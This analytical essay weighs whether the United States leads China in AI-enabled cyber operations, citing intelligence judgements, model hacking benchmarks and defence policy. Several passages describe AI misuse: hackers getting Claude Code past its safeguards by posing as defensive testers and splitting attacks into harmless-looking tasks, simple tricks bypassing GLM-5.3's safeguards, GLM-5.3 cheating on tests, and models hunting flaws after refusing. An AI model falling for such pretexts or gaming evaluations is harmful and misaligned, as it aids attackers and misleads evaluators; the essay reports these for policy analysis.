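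Shah's argument does not depend on these two claims. A country with many skilled people, a supply of unknown flaws and hidden access to its rival's infrastructure would be a formidable opponent even if its AI models were somewhat worse. Officials would reply that AI lets a smaller American force do the work of a larger one, a possibility she does not address.

Her main conclusion has some official support. In its public annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, judged that China was now "probably" equal to the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. It attributed this to how China organises its cyber work. The Chinese military had reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and pooled their technical skills, which let its hackers keep changing their tools and better combine cyber attacks with other military operations. The MIVD also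 described a large network of companies and research institutes with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software. Within one military unit, several teams had competed to find flaws in the same type of device.

The MIVD did not give AI as a reason for its judgement, so its finding is about offensive power in general. It mentioned elsewhere that Russian hackers were using AI to automate some attacks. Shah writes that China "even outpaces" the United States in offence, but the Dutch judgement she cites does not support a claim that strong.

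Dutch intelligence, an allied service, has less reason than a think tank to exaggerate, and it sees Chinese operations firsthand. However, it published only one cautious sentence without explaining its method, and it may not know everything the NSA can do. The Record's *China's cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence* noted that the American intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment called China's capabilities "formidable" but did not declare the two countries equal.

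### Why better offence may not help

Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who co-wrote the Biden administration's 2023 cyber strategy, also considers China a peer. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, he is less interested in ranking the two countries than in whether American strength in offence would solve the problem. He argues that it would not, for reasons that apply with or without AI.

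To disrupt Chinese hackers, Cyber Command first has to get into their networks and stay there long enough to prepare a tailored attack. China makes this difficult by filtering traffic at its borders, imposing security rules on network operators and replacing foreign technology with its own. Even a successful attack may achieve little, because the hackers can switch to another of their many contractors. Ferren accepts that such operations have worked against Islamic State propagandists and ransomware gangs, but those groups had far fewer resources than China.

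Ferren also does not expect threats of retaliation to work. China spies to become technologically self-sufficient, and it gains hidden access to American infrastructure to prepare for war, a practice known as pre-positioning. He thinks Beijing values both too highly to give them up under pressure from cyber attacks alone. The United States tried to set limits on commercial theft in 2015 and later on pre-positioning, but neither limit held. Constant peacetime attacks would also take people away from preparing for a war, in which cyber operations are most useful alongside conventional forces.

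Ferren says AI is not a "silver bullet", since it helps defenders as well as attackers and China is investing in it too. He does not discuss Mythos, which could make Chinese networks easier to get into but would not stop China from replacing what it lost. He would focus on defence, setting minimum security rules for critical infrastructure and strengthening military networks. If Chinese planners doubted that a cyber attack could paralyse the American military in a crisis over Taiwan, they would have less reason to risk a war.

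Anne Neuberger, who was President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, also bases her argument on these exposed networks. In *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, she argued that the United States "has fallen behind" by failing to secure its "digital home front". Thousands of private companies own American infrastructure, and some can afford only outdated software and weak protection. The law bars the government from monitoring many of their networks without consent. China's internet censorship system can also detect malicious code, and the authorities there can monitor important networks in real time.

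Neuberger argues that this weakness also undermines American offence. A president who doubts that the country could withstand a series of cyber attacks can't convincingly threaten to start one. China has less to fear from retaliation, so it can take more risks. Like Shah, she is describing cyber power as a whole, but she gives AI a much larger part in the remedy.

### What Neuberger would build with AI

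In the Foreign Affairs essay, Neuberger proposed that the government and private owners build "digital twins" of several hundred of the most sensitive infrastructure systems. These are virtual copies that use live data to mimic the real systems. Security teams could attack the copy of a power grid or water system, see which flaws would cause serious disruption and fix those first, without endangering the service. The twin would also give them a record of normal behaviour, so if valves in the real system began to open at odd times, they could look for an intruder before anything broke.

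She suggested that the Department of Energy begin with the power grid, because it already has models of the grid, close ties with energy companies and AI experts at national laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore. Other sectors would follow. Digital twins of regional grids could show how a failure would spread, and a president deciding how to respond to China could see an estimate of how well the country would withstand an attack. The government has no such estimate now, since it can't see what protects thousands of private systems.

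Neuberger acknowledged that the copies would take time to build and would need detailed data that owners may regard as commercial secrets. Making them is also risky, because a precise model of how to cause a blackout would be valuable to hackers. A small water company that learns of a flaw may still lack the money to fix it.

In a lecture the same year, she also called for a national alert system to detect and block attacks on the most critical infrastructure as they happen, according to *Geopolitics and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford University's security centre. She has since joined the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and still recommends "digital replicas" of energy and water systems, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*.

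Neuberger and Ferren disagree about deterrence. Neuberger wants the United States to declare that pre-positioning in certain civilian systems is unacceptable, and to be ready to strike military targets that Beijing values if China does it anyway. She believes stronger defences would make this threat credible. Ferren calls deterrence by cyber attack alone "an illusion", and Shah also thinks the policy has failed.

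### Better models and weaker defences

Much of this can be true at once, because the United States can have the better models and the weaker defences. Neuberger opens her essay by calling American companies world leaders in AI. McGuire's seven months would hardly matter if American networks were already secure. Rudd and Sutton told Congress that Chinese hackers were working their way into American infrastructure, and CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes a country that has "built a powerful offense but has dangerously neglected defense".

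In that case the Pentagon's AI programmes could succeed and still leave the country exposed. Cyber Command defends military networks, but private companies own most of the infrastructure that worries Neuberger. CISA, the civilian agency that helps those companies, has lost about a third of its workforce, according to Ferren, and faster tools for military hackers would not make up for that.

Two disagreements remain. The White House and Spooner consider the United States ahead in offence, while the Dutch service thinks China has probably caught up. If China had a more autonomous version of Mythos years ago, it can't be seven months behind in finding software flaws, even if its general models still trail.

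## What the disagreement turns on, and the evidence

People who disagree about whether the United States is ahead differ on three questions: how far American models lead in hacking and who gets to use them, whether the Pentagon can turn money and access into working operations, and how much a strong offence is worth while civilian networks at home remain open to attack. Public evidence is best on the models, because outsiders can test them.

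### How far Chinese models trail

The most detailed public comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage on the way to a working exploit, from reproducing a crash to running an attacker's code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The best models reached the final stage on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi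 K3 did not reach it on any.

In the other test, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a good score is weak evidence that a model could successfully attack a well-guarded target.

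The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. That is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, so anyone copying their models' output would collect few good examples of hacking.

Researchers measure the gap in time by finding the first closed model that matched a new open-weight model's score and counting the days between the two. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), using simulated networks and 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar estimate using GLM-5.2's successor,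 GLM-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability rather than hacking.

| Source | What it measured | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

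McGuire's seven-month estimate is therefore at the upper end of the measured range. UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. Raschka's figure grew from 64 to 93 days only because a month passed without a better open-weight model.

All these figures compare publicly available models. American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, and Chinese laboratories may have too. Public tests could not detect the secret Chinese equivalent of Mythos that Shah mentions, but nothing in the results for China's published models points to one.

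### The newest Chinese models

UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos made in April. GLM-5.3, released in August, made part of that jump. It trailed only two American models in Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, as the first version of Mythos could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

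Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if officials see open-weight rivals as dangerous. But Z.ai, which has the opposite interest, also rated its model close to the American ones. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model got some answers right by cheating in tests by the security company Irregular.

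Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had removed material on cyber attacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. So Moonshot more than doubled the score in about three months without building a new model from scratch.

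The 33 percent is very close to what UK AISI and CAISI measured for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. If Moonshot used the same test, K3.1 Pro scored higher in October than the top American models had averaged in July. That would make the lag in writing exploits about three months, but it would not show that the model can carry out a long attack equally well.

### Models as attackers on a live network

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton gave 18 American and Chinese models control of a real computer and had them attack a corporate network. It also asked them to find flaws in compiled software, the form in which programs run, without the source code that programmers write. It checked the results against the network's own logs. The firm sells AI cyber products and added another around the time of the study, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*,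 so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026), Mythos scored 80 out of 100. The next-best American model, Grok-4.5, scored 49, and the best Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored 38 and 37, so much of the American lead came from one model. Mythos was also the only model to understand a previously unseen flaw in a large software library well enough to exploit it. That skill is valuable to the NSA, which will seldom have the source code of the Chinese software it wants to break into.

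By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the test to 30 models. More American models had joined Mythos near the top, and the top five were all American. The highest Chinese score for carrying out an attack had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model, but American models kept a clear lead in finding flaws.

Another of the August results makes the lead look less secure. Claude Sonnet, a weaker Anthropic model, rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to a "harness", software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback on its actions. The firm had not tested Chinese models with a similar harness, but suspected that they would improve a great deal too. Z.ai or a Chinese military unit could write such software without waiting for a better model.

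### Who can use the American lead

The leading models belong to companies, which sell access to customers around the world. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

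Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its work. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the victims, but China's hackers had been able to carry out that operation without a Chinese model.

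Companies have since tightened their controls. Every American provider in Booz Allen's October test restricted autonomous attacks, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Some of these models would still look for flaws after refusing to attack. A blocked hacker can also turn to an open-weight model. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

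Stealing a model would be worse than misusing it through an account. A company can close an account, but a spy who copied a model's parameters could run it in China without monitoring and remove its safeguards. China would have that model's abilities at once, however far behind tests had shown its own models to be. Distillation is slower and gives a less exact copy. Export controls on chips would limit how many copies a thief could run, but a few might be enough for a small team of skilled hackers.

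American agencies can arrange access without the usual restrictions, and the June executive order offers them up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer's other trusted partners get it. Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to clear software for a classified network. The longer-term advantage over China depends on how well companies keep Chinese users out and protect their own models from theft.

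It also depends on the companies' willingness to sell. The dispute with Anthropic shows that a quarrel over terms, or the government's own restrictions, can interrupt supply. Cyber Command's plan to make models interchangeable reduces this risk, but the replacement may be worse. Anthropic made the top model in both of Booz Allen's rankings, and in August only Anthropic's models found the hidden flaw in the software library. If the Pentagon had been cut off from them then, no other supplier in the test could have replaced that ability.

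### Whether money and access become capability

Funding and models don't help much if nobody fits them into the work. Matishak reported in September that current and former officials could not tell where Cyber Command's AI effort was centred. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," said a command official who was not authorised to speak publicly. Others wanted Green, the new chief AI officer, to become a "one-stop shop" for AI. These sources are anonymous and may have a stake in how the command is organised, but their accounts fit with the command's decision to replicate its task force across the organisation.

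It is useful for units to build some of their own tools. A unit that tracks Chinese hackers needs different data and tools from one that protects a weapons system, and the Booz Allen result suggests that the software built around a model can matter as much as the model. But five units waste money and effort if each buys the same software and seeks its own security approval. A tool that works in one unit may then never reach the others.

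The structure around them is scattered too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2025 that about 500 organisations in the Pentagon had roles in cyberspace operations, with some potential overlap. The report did not cover AI, but a programme spanning that many organisations will need many separate agreements on data and access.

Cyber Command has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2025 Trump dismissed Haugh, who had created the AI task force in 2024. Lt. Gen. William Hartman then ran the command and the NSA as acting head for almost a year until Rudd took over. The AI project's first budget request and the creation of the chief AI officer's post both came in that period, and the post has since changed hands. An acting leader can keep a programme going but is less able to force units to give up their own projects.

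*Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Sutton told a conference on 22 September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". She presented this partly as a success, because the military had been able to conduct cyber operations as a traditional military activity since 2018 and commanders now wanted them alongside conventional attacks. She was also admitting that the force is too small to meet the demand, as Rudd had told the Senate in April.

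AI could close part of that gap. It can read stolen documents, examine malicious software and draft code while people do other work. But the number of operations may depend more on steps that AI speeds up less, such as gaining access to a closed network, predicting side effects, and getting approval from a commander or lawyer. If approval takes three weeks, the operation will still take at least three weeks, even if AI cuts the coding from a week to an hour.

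Public examples of success are hard to judge. Trump and others said a cyber attack caused power cuts during the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Otto reported that experts told CyberScoop hackers may have contributed, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the cuts. Otto did not report any claim that AI was involved.

The evidence of adoption is better. The Army has agents working on a live network, Cyber Command says its tools have found malicious activity that people had missed, and the NSA has used Mythos. The Pentagon is therefore doing more than buying licences and holding demonstrations. But officials have not published counts of operations before and after AI was introduced, so it is unclear how much more the force can do.

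### What China's hackers have already reached

Two Chinese campaigns explain why critics doubt that better offence would be enough. In February 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies found little there worth spying on, and concluded that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. Some of the victims were in Guam, a Pacific island with bases that American forces would need in a war over Taiwan.

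Salt Typhoon was mainly an espionage campaign. Its hackers got into at least nine American telecommunications companies, took records of who had called whom, and listened to the calls of a small number of senior political figures. Neuberger, then at the White House, said in December 2024 that one administrator's account at one company had given them access to more than 100,000 routers.

Neither campaign needed an advanced AI model. Volt Typhoon's hackers relied mainly on badly maintained equipment, stolen passwords and the stealthy methods Shah describes. American agencies could get much better at breaking into Chinese networks without removing any of these hackers from American water companies.

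### Why access to Chinese networks is scarce

Supporters of a stronger offence reply that the United States could hold Chinese systems at risk in the same way. To do that, its hackers have to learn which equipment a target uses, obtain a copy to study, find a flaw, reach the target from outside and then stay hidden, perhaps for years. Mythos may be very good at finding the flaw, but it can't make a machine reachable that its owner keeps off the internet. UK AISI's simulated attacks don't measure how hard it is to reach a target, because they start with the attacker already inside the network.

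Access also has to be renewed. A routine update may close a way in, and China's replacement of foreign equipment, which Ferren describes, can undo years of preparation at once. Using access for an attack will often reveal it, so a commander has to decide whether the current target is worth losing access that might be needed in a war. AI could make new ways in easier to find, which would be one of its most valuable uses for Cyber Command.

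Nobody outside government knows how much access the United States has to Chinese systems. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time. Washington did not confirm it. If the accusation is true, the NSA can get into important Chinese systems, but one case doesn't show how many it could disrupt at once.

### Fewer people to protect civilian networks

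CISA lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people. The Trump administration argued that the agency had strayed from its core mission. In January 2025 the administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon. The board's job was to work out how major intrusions had happened and what others should change.

Government networks have gaps too. CyberScoop reported that an inspector general found most federal agencies had failed to meet CISA's orders on cloud security. A CISA adviser can help a small utility decide what to fix first, and an AI model can replace only part of that help.

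### The same models can help defenders

The best reply to the critics is that strong models also repair software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders before comparable models were widely available. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once a supplier fixes a flaw, neither China nor criminals can use it against an updated system. McGuire wanted the country to use its lead this way.

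Defenders also have the advantage of being able to run a model on their own source code and network records, while an attacker works from outside. AI can also watch for intruders who, like Volt Typhoon's, use no new flaw. Booz Allen says its defensive methods cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent in testing. However, ExecutiveBiz reported this figure alongside the firm's new product, and a laboratory network is easier to defend than a national one.

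Finding and fixing a flaw can also help attackers who act before users install the update. When programmers fix open-source software such as the Firefox browser, they may publish the changed code before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks that cost roughly $1,000 each and required only one click from the victim.

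Browsers update themselves within days, but utilities take much longer to install patches, and the number of patches is growing fast. The Record reported that Microsoft's monthly release in September 2026 covered nearly 1,000 flaws.

October brought so many serious disclosures that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that "the system" was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He expected reported flaws to keep increasing for a long time before leveling off. Large technology companies can probably get through that period with AI and their own security teams, but the small utilities and local governments that Neuberger worries about lack the staff and money to do the same.
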